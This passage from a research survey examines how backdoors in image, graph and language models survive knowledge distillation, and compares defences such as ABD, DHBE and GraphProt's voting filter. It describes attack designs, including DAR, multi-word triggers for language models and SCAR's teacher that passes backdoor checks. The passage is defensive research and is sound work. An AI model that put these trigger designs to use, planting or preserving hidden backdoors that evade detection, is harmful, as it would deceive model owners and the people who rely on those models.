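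This explanation doesn't cover the patches from the single photograph, because the teacher isn't used to make them. Yet the grid and the Trojan watermark worked almost every time on students trained with those patches. Hong and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar images, which the teacher classifies with low confidence, activate some of the same neurons as the trigger. The teacher's soft labels would then reveal part of the hidden rule.

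To test this, they trained a simple classifier to tell from the teacher's outputs whether an image was clean or triggered. It classified patches as triggered three to four times as often for the Trojan watermark as for an invisible trigger that rarely reaches the student. This fits their explanation, but the comparison covers only two triggers. The same test showed no clear pattern on generated images.

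A defender who replaces missing training graphs with public ones therefore has to check both whether the public graphs contain a trigger and how closely they resemble the original data. This is consistent with GraphNAD's results for the fixed-subgraph trigger, where repairing AIDS models with NCI1 molecules left more of the backdoor than repairing them with real AIDS graphs.

### Anti-Backdoor Data-Free distillation

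Hong and colleagues propose Anti-Backdoor Data-Free distillation (ABD), a defence that works with existing data-free methods. It has one part for the transfer images and another for the student.

The part for the images relies on the observation that a backdoor usually depends on a few strong channels, the separate feature maps that a layer computes. An ordinary prediction combines many channels. ABD makes a copy of the teacher, $\tilde{T}$, and randomly reorders the channels in its last layers. This ruins most ordinary predictions but often leaves the backdoor working. An image is therefore suspicious if the shuffled copy still agrees with the teacher, which gives it a low score

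$$s(x) = \ln D_{KL}\big(\tilde{T}(x) \,\|\, T(x)\big).$$

In one test, this score ranked a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one 98% of the time. ABD steers the generator away from images on which the teacher and the shuffled copy agree. If the images already exist, ABD gives the suspicious ones less weight in training.

The other part, self-retrospection, runs near the end of training. It searches for a single change that alters the student's output on as many images as possible, then trains the student to ignore that change. This resembles the trigger search and unlearning described earlier, but needs only the student and the artificial images.

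Hong and colleagues tested shuffling and self-retrospection separately and together, without first selecting shuffles that work well. Shuffling alone cut the grid's success rate from 88% to 0.3%, but left the Trojan watermark's at 57%. With self-retrospection alone, the rates were 76% for the grid and 44% for the watermark. With both, they were 0.7% and 22.5%, so each part can block something that the other misses.

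Over the ten triggers, ABD reduced average attack success from 48% to 10%. It also lowered the students' average accuracy from 78% to 72%, compared with about 93% for the teachers. ABD can lower accuracy even when there is almost no backdoor to remove. One of the invisible triggers worked on only 0.3% of images without ABD, but the defence still lowered that student's accuracy by 11 points. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell when to skip ABD.

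Shuffling requires the teacher's weights, so a black-box defender could use only self-retrospection. On graphs, self-retrospection would have to search over inserted subgraphs or changed node features instead of altered pixels.

### DHBE

Yan, Li and colleagues (2023) found the same problem as Hong and colleagues. When they distilled backdoored image models with a data-free generator and no defence, the triggers still worked 50% of the time on average, and up to 98% for some. Their method, *DHBE*, suppresses the backdoor throughout distillation.

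DHBE trains three networks together. A sample generator produces images $x$ on which teacher and student disagree, and a trigger generator produces small patches $p$ that change the student's output as much as possible. The student minimises

$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big\|T(x) - S(x)\big\|_1 + \lambda \big\|S(x) - S(x+p)\big\|_1\Big],$$

where each term adds up the absolute differences between raw class scores. The first term copies the teacher, including any backdoor that the generated images reveal. The second trains the student to ignore whichever patch currently affects it most. DHBE thus combines the survey's two proposals, distillation and a constrained loss, and needs no real data. Its $\lambda$ of 0.1 corresponds to $\mu = 10$ in the constrained loss written out earlier, although DHBE uses absolute rather than squared differences.

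Yan and colleagues tested it on nine CIFAR-10 models with patch triggers of three sizes:

| Method | Clean images used | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | | 87.3% | 95.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 2,000 | 14.3% | 90.6% |
| NAD | 2,000 | 3.6% | 90.6% |
| DHBE | None | 1.6% | 94.3% |

Of the three repair methods, DHBE leaves the lowest attack success and the highest accuracy, without using any real images. Yan and colleagues also pasted the trigger into an image nine times instead of once. On three of the models, this raised average attack success from 2% to 60% after fine-tuning and from 4% to 62% after NAD, but only to 1.2% after DHBE. So even when the standard trigger rarely works on a repaired model, a stronger version can still activate a weakened backdoor. A defender testing a repaired GNN could insert several copies of each candidate trigger.

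These results don't transfer easily to a black-box defender. DHBE starts the student from the backdoored model's weights, which saves time and probably accounts for part of the high accuracy. It also backpropagates through the teacher to train the sample generator. With the published settings, the teacher processes about 7.7 million images, which would take nearly a day at a hundred queries a second. A black-box version could start from a fresh student and train the generator using only the student's gradient, as StealGNN does, but the resulting student might be less accurate.

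Another difficulty is that DHBE assumes triggers are small. On the scale Yan and colleagues use, a 5×5 colour patch can change an image by at most 75 units, while cats and dogs, the two most similar classes in CIFAR-10, are about 283 units apart. The student can therefore ignore small patches without confusing the classes. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the gap may be narrower when classes differ only in fine detail, though DHBE also worked on a set of faces.

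Graphs may have no such gap. Changing a single bond can change a molecule's true class, while the 13-node trigger from the Twitter experiment can change up to 78 connections. A penalty on every change of that size would also make the model ignore real differences between graphs. To use DHBE on graphs, a defender would need a better measure of which changes should not affect the class.

### Triggers that occur in clean data

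All these defences assume that ordinary data does not contain the trigger. An attacker can instead choose a pattern that some ordinary inputs already contain. The teacher then applies the hidden rule to those inputs during distillation, and the student learns the rule from them.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, tested such a backdoor, DAR, on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They compared it with four conventional attacks and distilled all the models on clean images. For two pairs of teacher and student, the results were:

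| Backdoor | Attack success, teachers | Attack success, students |
|---|---|---|
| Four conventional attacks | 96–100% | 0.1–1.0% |
| DAR, two versions | 99.9–100% | 94.8–99.0% |

The conventional triggers almost disappeared, as the toy model predicts, but DAR hardly weakened. The paper's abstract gives DAR's success rate in students as above 96%, which is true of three of the four results. When the students had quite different architectures, DAR still worked 85% to 96% of the time.

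Measurements inside the networks support this explanation. When the model processes ordinary images, the channels that drive DAR contribute much more than those that drive a conventional backdoor, which contribute very little. Lee and colleagues conclude that a backdoor persists when the hidden rule affects the teacher's outputs on the student's transfer set.

A small extension of the toy model shows how common the pattern has to be. Suppose a share $q$ of the transfer graphs naturally contain the trigger, and the student already matches the teacher on the rest of the evidence. The loss is then $q(b-10)^2$. With a step size of $\eta$, a fresh student's trigger weight after $n$ steps is

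$$b_n = 10\left[1 - (1 - 2\eta q)^n\right].$$

The trigger lets a fake account with a clean score of −3 pass as genuine once $b$ exceeds 3. With $\eta = 0.1$, this takes 36 steps if 5% of the graphs contain the pattern, and about 1,800 if only 0.1% do. The student learns the rule more slowly when the pattern is rare, but can still learn it if training is long enough.

True labels counteract this because they don't follow the attacker's rule. If the loss gives the teacher's scores a weight of $w$ and the true labels $1-w$, the toy model's $b$ settles at $10w$ instead of 10. One version of DAR behaved somewhat like this, with its success rate falling from 95% to 53% when Lee and colleagues reduced the teacher's weight from 0.7 to 0.5. The other version's success rate fell only from 99% to 95%, so a defender can't rely on labels alone.

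DAR also worked with transfer images from outside ImageNet. With everyday photographs from another dataset, it worked on every triggered image. With computer-generated pictures, the students were only about 15% accurate, but DAR still worked at least 95% of the time. A student can learn the backdoor much better than the task, so distilling with unrealistic artificial graphs may still pass on the backdoor.

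DAR stopped working only when the distillation covered 50 classes and left out the target class. Its success rate was then zero, compared with 95% to 100% when the target class was included. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the transfer set has to show the rule. However, a student that never learns to predict the target class can't be tricked into predicting it, so the success rate would be zero even if they were wrong. Leaving out the target class also isn't much use to a defender who needs the student to predict it.

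Before DAR, *INK* (2023) had already described a natural image backdoor that students inherit. In language models, the transfer set doesn't need to contain the whole trigger. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, found that earlier backdoors mostly failed to reach the student. They then built triggers out of several words that often occur separately in the texts people use for distillation. The full combination is rare, so the teacher seems normal, but the student can learn the backdoor from the separate words. The backdoor often survived even when the attacker knew only part of the transfer set.

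### Backdoors that come from the transfer set

Someone may also have planted triggers in the transfer set. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (2025) considers an attacker who contributes a small share of the images to a public dataset and has no control over the teacher or the training. The student can end up with a backdoor even though the teacher has none. A defender who distills a suspect GNN on public graphs could introduce a new backdoor while removing the old one.

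*Inherited or Learned?* (2026) shows that a student's backdoor can differ from its teacher's even when both respond to the same trigger. Its students were distilled from backdoored language models on 3,000 prompts, 5% of which contained the trigger. In the Gemma model family, the teachers responded to the trigger anywhere in the instruction, but their students responded only when it came at the end. Models trained on the same data without a teacher also responded only to a trigger at the end, so the students seem to have learned this rule from the prompts. A trigger that fails in one position may therefore still work in another, and a defender working with graphs would be wise to attach each candidate trigger to several different nodes.

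### Backdoors that appear only after distillation

Distillation can also activate a backdoor that the teacher doesn't show. *Taught Well Learned Ill* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents SCAR, an attack of this kind on image classifiers. The teacher classifies triggered images correctly, so it can pass a backdoor check, but a student distilled from it on clean images misclassifies the triggered ones.

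This differs from the toy model, where a fresh student learns nothing about a trigger it never sees because the trigger has its own weight. Real networks share weights between tasks, so the teacher's outputs on clean images influence everything the student learns, including how it treats unfamiliar patterns. SCAR's attacker controls the teacher's training and simulates distillation during it, choosing a teacher whose outputs on clean images lead students towards the backdoor. Chen and colleagues found that a simpler approach, which only masks an existing backdoor in the teacher, often failed to produce one in the student.

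It is less clear how much of SCAR's effect comes from the teacher. The attacker optimises the trigger before training the teacher, and an optimised trigger can exploit weaknesses that clean models share, as GTA's triggers do on graphs. Researchers could find out by testing SCAR's trigger on students distilled from a clean teacher. *BackWeak* (2025) argues that a genuine backdoor's trigger should have almost no effect on a clean model, and proposes an attack meant to meet this condition and still pass to students.

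SCAR is a particular problem for the survey's proposal because the proposal starts from the results of backdoor detection. If detection finds nothing, the owner has no reason to suspect the teacher and may distil it only to get a smaller model. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend checking every distilled student, even if its teacher has passed. When the teacher is a black box, the student is also easier to check, because the defender has its weights and can use gradients to search for triggers.

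### What happens to watermarks on graphs

The best evidence on whether GNN backdoors survive distillation comes from research on ownership watermarks, many of which are deliberate backdoors. Owners want the trigger to survive copying, so researchers have tested whether distillation removes it, with conflicting results.

In *Watermarking Graph Neural Networks based on Backdoor Attacks*, the watermark for graph classification is a fully connected group of nodes about a fifth the size of an average graph. For node classification, it is a fixed value in some of a node's features. The distillation used half of the test data as the transfer set and a student with the same architecture as the teacher. After distillation, the watermark still worked on 81% to 98% of marked graphs and about 99% of marked nodes. In ten clean models trained on NCI1, it worked at most 15% of the time.

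*WGLE* (Li and Liu, 2025) tested the node-classification version of the same watermark and got the opposite result. Li and Liu queried each watermarked model on 80% of its training nodes, without the true labels, and trained a copy on the model's soft labels. The ownership test recognised none of the copies on any of the six datasets. The test requires a watermark success rate above 50%, so some copies may have kept a weaker response. Zhao and colleagues also found that several watermarks lost most of their signal in distilled copies.

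The students' starting weights might explain the conflict, but differences in architecture don't, because on one of the six datasets the copy had the same architecture as the original. The 2021 paper doesn't state what weights its students started from, but it also reports fine-tuning the watermarked models directly. In all 18 comparisons on graph classification, the watermark's success rate after distillation is within 1.6 points of its rate after fine-tuning. Students that started from their teachers' weights would produce this pattern, and in the toy model such students keep the backdoor.

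If that is right, the watermark results match the image results, in which a student trained from scratch on ordinary data usually loses an artificial trigger. Repeating the 2021 experiment with random starting weights would be an easy way to check. There are other possible explanations, such as that Li and Liu marked a larger share of each node's features, or that they were comparing the watermark with one of their own.

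Their own watermark, WGLE, adjusts how strongly the model's predictions differ between the two ends of chosen edges, without relying on misclassification. One version, designed for owners with a large training graph, survived copying on five of the six datasets. Two other versions, which place the watermark on a generated graph, did not. This would make sense if the surviving version uses edges from the training graph, since the copier queried most of that graph and would have copied the adjusted predictions too. If so, the watermark persists in a GNN because of the same property that makes DAR persist.

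Entangled watermarks, which Hengrui Jia and others proposed as a defence against model extraction, deliberately make a model use the same internal features for the watermark and for its ordinary task. Someone who copies the model then has difficulty learning the task without also learning the watermark. An attacker could do the same with a harmful backdoor.

### Common patterns in graphs

Whether a trigger counts as foreign depends on the data. The following is inferred from the image and language results, not from graph experiments.

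Suppose the trigger is a group of six nodes that are all linked to each other, which is roughly the size of the watermark on NCI1. Each node needs five links, but a carbon atom forms at most four bonds, so ordinary organic molecules don't contain such groups. If a student is trained on real molecules, its training data would probably never include the trigger. In COLLAB, a set of scientists' collaboration networks, such groups are common because six people who write a paper together are all linked. A backdoor that responds to them would affect the teacher's soft labels on many clean graphs, and those labels would pass it on to the student.

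The clean-model results reported at the start are consistent with this difference. Inserting a dense subgraph doubled the share of COLLAB graphs that a clean GNN assigned to the target class. Dense subgraphs evidently affect how the model classifies ordinary graphs, so a student can't simply learn to ignore them.

Exact copies of the trigger may not be necessary either. The Twitter experiment suggested that a backdoored model may respond to density in general. If so, ordinary accounts with fairly dense groups of followers would activate the rule a little and give the student's trigger weight a gradient. This resembles the language-model triggers whose words occur separately in clean text. Message passing might strengthen the effect, because a GNN represents a large pattern by combining information from small neighbourhoods, which many graphs share.

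Motif-BA already builds its triggers from small patterns that recur in the data, and Yang and colleagues' survey also lists a "clean-graph" backdoor for node classification. An attacker could build a feature trigger from words that many documents in a citation network contain. GraphNAD and GCleaner both suppressed Motif-BA, but they used real clean graphs and did more than copy the teacher's outputs, so their success doesn't show that plain distillation would work.

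Before training the student, a defender who has a reconstructed trigger can count how many transfer graphs contain it or something close to it, and check whether the teacher favours the target class on those graphs. Removing them is reasonable if the pattern has nothing to do with the task. But if the pattern is, for example, a ring that helps determine whether a molecule is toxic, removing those graphs would also remove examples the student needs to learn from.

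A few labelled graphs would help more. A rule that applies to ordinary inputs has to make the teacher misclassify some of them, and in Lee and colleagues' experiments DAR lowered the teachers' accuracy by 1.6 to 3.6 points. An owner might not notice a drop that small in overall accuracy, but the errors should be concentrated in graphs that share a pattern, and nearly all of them should assign the same class. A defender who groups the teacher's mistakes by shared subgraphs therefore has a chance of finding the trigger.

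## How does removal compare with filtering each input?

A defender can also leave the backdoored model as it is and change the graphs it receives. *Defense-as-a-Service* describes a typical case, in which a business uses a third party's model to serve its customers and a malicious customer submits a graph containing a trigger. If the business filters every graph before querying the model, it doesn't have to find the trigger or even know that the model has a backdoor.

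That paper is an earlier version of *GraphProt*, whose six authors include all three who wrote the survey. GraphProt requires only the ability to query the model, and it works only for graph classification.

### Voting on fragments of a graph

GraphProt processes each incoming graph in three steps:

1. It splits the nodes into two clusters by their links, and separately into two clusters by their features. Each time, it treats the smaller cluster as suspicious. It deletes the nodes that are suspicious both times.
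2. It draws several subgraphs from the remaining nodes, by default five, each with about a fifth of the nodes.
3. It queries the model on each subgraph and returns the class with the most votes.

The three versions differ in the second step. GraphProt-R picks nodes at random. GraphProt-T first groups the nodes by their links and takes one from each group, so each subgraph covers the graph more evenly. GraphProt-TF does the same and then sets a random 20% of the features to zero.

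Suppose a molecule has 16 atoms, about the average in the AIDS dataset, and the clustering misses all five atoms that carry the trigger. Each three-node subgraph then contains about one trigger node on average and can never contain the whole trigger. The method works if this part of the trigger is too small to activate the backdoor but three atoms are still enough to classify the molecule.

### Test results

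Yang and colleagues tested GraphProt on six datasets and three GNN designs: the GCN, the GAT and SAGE, which combines each node's features with those of a sample of its neighbours. They compared it with fine-pruning, with GNNSecurer (a detector that uses explanation tools and needs access to the model) and with randomised smoothing.

Randomised smoothing classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and returns the most common answer. *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2020) used it to prove the first robustness guarantee for GNNs in general, by randomly changing which nodes are linked.

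The table covers GTA with five-node triggers. "Accuracy lost" is relative to a clean model. The averages come from the published results for all 18 combinations of dataset and design, and differ somewhat from those in the paper's text.

| | AIDS with a GCN: attack success | Accuracy lost (points) | All 18: attack success | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model | 99.8% | 0.7 | 93.9% | 1.4 |
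| Clean model | 16.5% | 0 | 16.2% | 0 |
| Fine-pruning | 35.9% | 9.7 | 30.1% | 10.0 |
| GNNSecurer | 21.2% | 8.3 | 21.2% | 5.9 |
| Randomised smoothing | 40.5% | 1.7 | 39.8% | 1.0 |
| GraphProt-R | 19.5% | 4.1 | 21.4% | 3.8 |
| GraphProt-T | 14.2% | 1.9 | 16.1% | 3.5 |
| GraphProt-TF | 5.8% | 4.9 | 16.9% | 6.4 |

The 5.8% on AIDS is GraphProt-TF's best result and isn't typical. On average, GraphProt-T defends slightly better than GraphProt-TF and loses about half as much accuracy, so it looks like the better default. The average attack success rate with GraphProt-T is also almost the same as on a clean model, which is about the most to expect from a defence against GTA.

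Randomised smoothing preserves accuracy best but leaves much more of the backdoor working, probably because it changes too little of the trigger. If each pair of nodes had a 10% chance of being changed, a five-node trigger, which has ten pairs, would gain or lose one edge on average. The experiments with random subgraphs on Twitter suggest that this would barely weaken the backdoor. Changing edges also leaves any trigger features in place.

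GraphProt-T did not bring the success rates of the other two attacks as close to those on clean models. On GCNs, it reduced the fixed-subgraph attack's average success rate from 73% to 12%, compared with 6% on a clean model. It reduced Motif-BA's from 90% to 15%, compared with 8% on a clean model. Some of the gap may be ordinary error, since a clean model would also make more mistakes if it had to classify fragments of each graph and take a vote.

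Larger triggers are harder to filter. On the AIDS dataset, attack success rose sharply once the trigger reached about eight nodes, half the size of an average molecule. The trigger's shape made little difference. Using more than five subgraphs improved both accuracy and protection at first, but then accuracy levelled off.

### An earlier version that needed retraining

Zhang and colleagues had already tried voting as a defence in the paper that introduced the fixed-subgraph attack, and their results are a reason for caution. For each incoming graph, they made 100 thinned copies. Each copy kept the links for a random 10% of the node pairs and dropped all others. On the Twitter data, the results depended on how the model had been trained:

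| Backdoored model trained on | Attack success after voting | Clean accuracy after voting |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary graphs | 97% | 43% |
| Thinned graphs | 35% | 69% |

With the ordinary model, voting made things worse. Attack success without any defence was 82%, and an accuracy of 43% is below chance for two classes. The model probably put nearly every thinned graph in the target class. Only the first row applies to a black-box defender, because training on thinned graphs requires retraining the model. Even the retrained model gave almost no protection when the trigger grew to 30% of an average graph.

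GraphProt didn't need retraining, possibly because its fragments keep the sampled nodes' original features, such as the type of atom. Those features may be enough to classify many molecules, much as StealGNN's copies learned well from nodes without any edges. In the Twitter experiment, by contrast, the only node feature was the number of links, which was recalculated after thinning, so both the links and the features looked unlike anything in the training data.

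Before relying on the filter, a defender can run a few hundred ordinary graphs through the model, with and without voting, and count how often the answer changes. The graphs don't need labels.

### Deriving the guarantee

GraphProt-R comes with a certificate, a proof that no trigger below a certain size can change the result of the vote. The proof depends on how often a random subgraph misses the trigger.

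Suppose the attacker alters $r$ of a graph's $n$ nodes, including their features and the edges among them. Each subgraph consists of $s$ random draws from the nodes, with replacement. The chance that a subgraph contains no altered node is

$$q = \left(\frac{n-r}{n}\right)^s.$$

Such a subgraph is the same whether or not the trigger is present, so the model gives the same answer. On the clean graph, let $p_A$ be the share of subgraphs that the model assigns to the leading class and $p_B$ the share for the runner-up. The trigger can affect only the remaining $1-q$ of the subgraphs. At worst, it takes that whole share from the leading class and gives it to the runner-up, so the leading class still wins if

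$$p_A - (1-q) > p_B + (1-q), \qquad \text{or} \qquad 2q > 2 - (p_A - p_B).$$

For a graph with 40 nodes, 8 draws per subgraph and a vote margin $p_A - p_B$ of 0.9, the condition is $2q > 1.1$, so $q$ must exceed 0.55. The guarantee holds with two altered nodes, where $q = (38/40)^8 \approx 0.66$, but not with three, where $q \approx 0.54$. The argument also works in reverse, so a defender who sees only the submitted graph can conclude from its margin that altering up to two nodes has not changed the vote.

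The preprint of *GraphProt* prints this condition with a 1 in place of the second 2. This is almost certainly a mistake. With a 1, the example would tolerate 12 altered nodes, although 94% of the subgraphs would then contain at least one of them. Yang and colleagues also give a theorem for triggers made of added nodes, which reduces to the version with 2 when the number of nodes stays the same. (Both theorems include small corrections for rounding, which are left out here.)

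### How far the guarantee reaches

Even a unanimous vote has a margin of only 1, so the guarantee requires $q$ to be above one half. When each subgraph is sampled with a fifth as many draws as the graph has nodes, $q$ is about $e^{-r/5}$ for $r$ altered nodes in a large graph, or 0.55 for three and 0.45 for four. The guarantee therefore covers at most about three altered nodes, however large the graph is. At this sampling rate, it never covers changes to five existing nodes, the trigger size in GraphProt's main tests.

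Smaller subgraphs would extend the guarantee but give the model less information. On AIDS and NCI1, the share of clean graphs that GraphProt-R classified correctly with a guarantee peaked at a sampling rate of about 20%, reaching 36.0% on AIDS and 24.1% on NCI1. Yang and colleagues also report higher figures for triggered graphs, 56.4% and 40.3%, but these refer to the condition with the misprint. If the researchers computed them with the 1, they are too high.

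The good results against five-node triggers are therefore only experimental, and an attacker who knows about the filter might succeed more often. Yang and colleagues call GraphProt's resistance to such attackers uncertain, which is why they looked for a proof. For example, an attacker who controls training could teach the model to respond to a single trigger node. In the 16-atom molecule, a subgraph with three random draws contains at least one of the five trigger nodes about two thirds of the time. If the clustering missed the trigger, the target class would then win a majority vote among five such subgraphs about 80% of the time.

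The guarantee also needs many more queries than the ordinary filter, because the defender has to estimate $p_A$ from a sample of votes. If five out of five subgraphs agree, the defender can say with 99.9% confidence only that $p_A$ is above 25%, and if 1,000 out of 1,000 agree, that lower bound rises to 99.3%. Yang and colleagues used 1,000 subgraphs when they measured certified accuracy.

Two further details could weaken the guarantee in practice. The theorems assume sampling from the whole graph, but GraphProt first deletes suspicious nodes, and a trigger might change which clean nodes it deletes. A defender who wants the guarantee should probably skip that step. The proof also assumes that the trigger leaves all other nodes unchanged. If a node's features include its number of links, attaching new nodes to it changes those features, so the defender has to recalculate them within each subgraph.

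*GNNCert* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) avoids the uncertainty from sampling. It uses a hash function, a fixed rule that turns node numbers into group numbers, to divide a graph's edges or node features among a set number of subgraphs. Each altered edge, or node with altered features, then affects only one vote. If 24 of 30 subgraphs vote for one class and 6 for another, reversing the result takes more than $(24-6)/2 = 9$ changed votes. This guarantee is certain, rather than 99.9% likely, and needs only 30 queries.

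Nine edges are still few, since even a five-node trigger can change ten. Xia and colleagues also found that training the model on such subgraphs made the guarantees much stronger, but a black-box defender can't do that.

No version of voting helps when every fragment contains the trigger. An attacker could cause this by slightly changing one feature on all of a graph's nodes, which makes $q$ zero. GraphProt's tests all use subgraph triggers, so they don't cover feature-only attacks such as SPEAR.

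### Purifying images

On images, a filter can destroy the trigger and then repair the damage to the image. ZIP, a purification method from 2023, transforms each image, for example by blurring it, then restores the lost content with a pretrained diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. ZIP is "zero-shot", meaning it needs no examples from the task.

*SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) adds a description of the original image to guide the restoration. A separate tagging model lists what the picture shows, such as "church" and "sky", and an image generator uses these tags and finer visual information to restore the blurred picture. The trigger usually doesn't affect the tags much, so the generator is unlikely to put it back.

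| Average over five attacks | CIFAR-10: attack success | Accuracy | Traffic signs: attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.9% | 89.4% | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| ZIP | 2.7% | 75.7% | 6.8% | 81.3% |
| SemPurify | 1.2% | 86.3% | 2.4% | 90.8% |

SemPurify takes about half a second for a larger photograph on a data-centre graphics processor, and ZIP takes about one second. Both rely on models already trained on ordinary pictures. A graph version would need a similar model for ordinary molecules or transaction networks, which is hard to get without clean graphs. GraphProt avoids this problem because it removes parts of a graph without having to restore them.

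### Comparing the costs

The table compares GraphProt with the two kinds of removal. The middle column covers a defender who copies the model using artificial graphs, and the last covers GCleaner and GraphNAD, which repair a model whose weights are available.

| | GraphProt | Copying through queries | Repair with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested on backdoored GNNs | Yes | Not with artificial graphs | Yes, with real clean graphs |
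| Queries to the service beforehand | None | Thousands to millions | None |
| Queries to the service per input | 5, or about 1,000 for the guarantee | None | None |
| Accuracy lost | 1 to 9 points | Varies widely | Up to 6 points in the main tests |
| Guarantee | For very small triggers | None | None |
| Backdoor afterwards | Still there | May pass to the copy | Mostly suppressed |

Filtering needs no queries in advance but adds queries to every prediction. In the earlier example, training a shared graph generator took 200,000 queries. Filtering uses that many after 40,000 graphs at five queries each, or after 200 graphs at 1,000 votes each. If the defender trains the generator through the student's gradient, which took 2,000 queries in the example, copying uses fewer queries than filtering after 400 graphs at five queries each. A bank that screens thousands of payments a day would soon save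 queries by copying, if the copy was accurate enough to use.

The delay is probably small for the five-query version, since the defender can send all five queries at once. Clustering by links takes longer as graphs grow, which could matter for a service that has to approve payments immediately.

Filtering's main drawback is that it protects only the inputs that pass through it. If someone queries the model directly, the trigger works as before. If the owner later shares the model, fine-tunes it or distils it into a smaller one, the backdoor may remain. But filtering can start immediately, while removal may need a long search for the trigger.

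### Filtering as a first step towards removal

A defender can use both methods. One extra query lets the defender compare the vote with the model's prediction for the whole graph. The two should often disagree on a triggered graph, with the model assigning the whole graph to the target class and most fragments to another. They will also disagree on some clean graphs, because voting lowers accuracy by a few points. But if many of the disagreements involve the same class and a similar subgraph, the defender has a candidate for both the target class and the trigger. A repair like BloGBaD's could then start from the triggered graphs.

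The defender could also distil from the filtered model instead of the original. The student would then learn from the votes, so a trigger in the transfer set would have less influence on the labels. This would work even if the service returned only hard labels, since four votes out of five give a rough soft label of 0.8. Taking five votes per input would require five times as many queries, and the student would also learn the mistakes that voting introduces. This combination appears to be untested on graphs.
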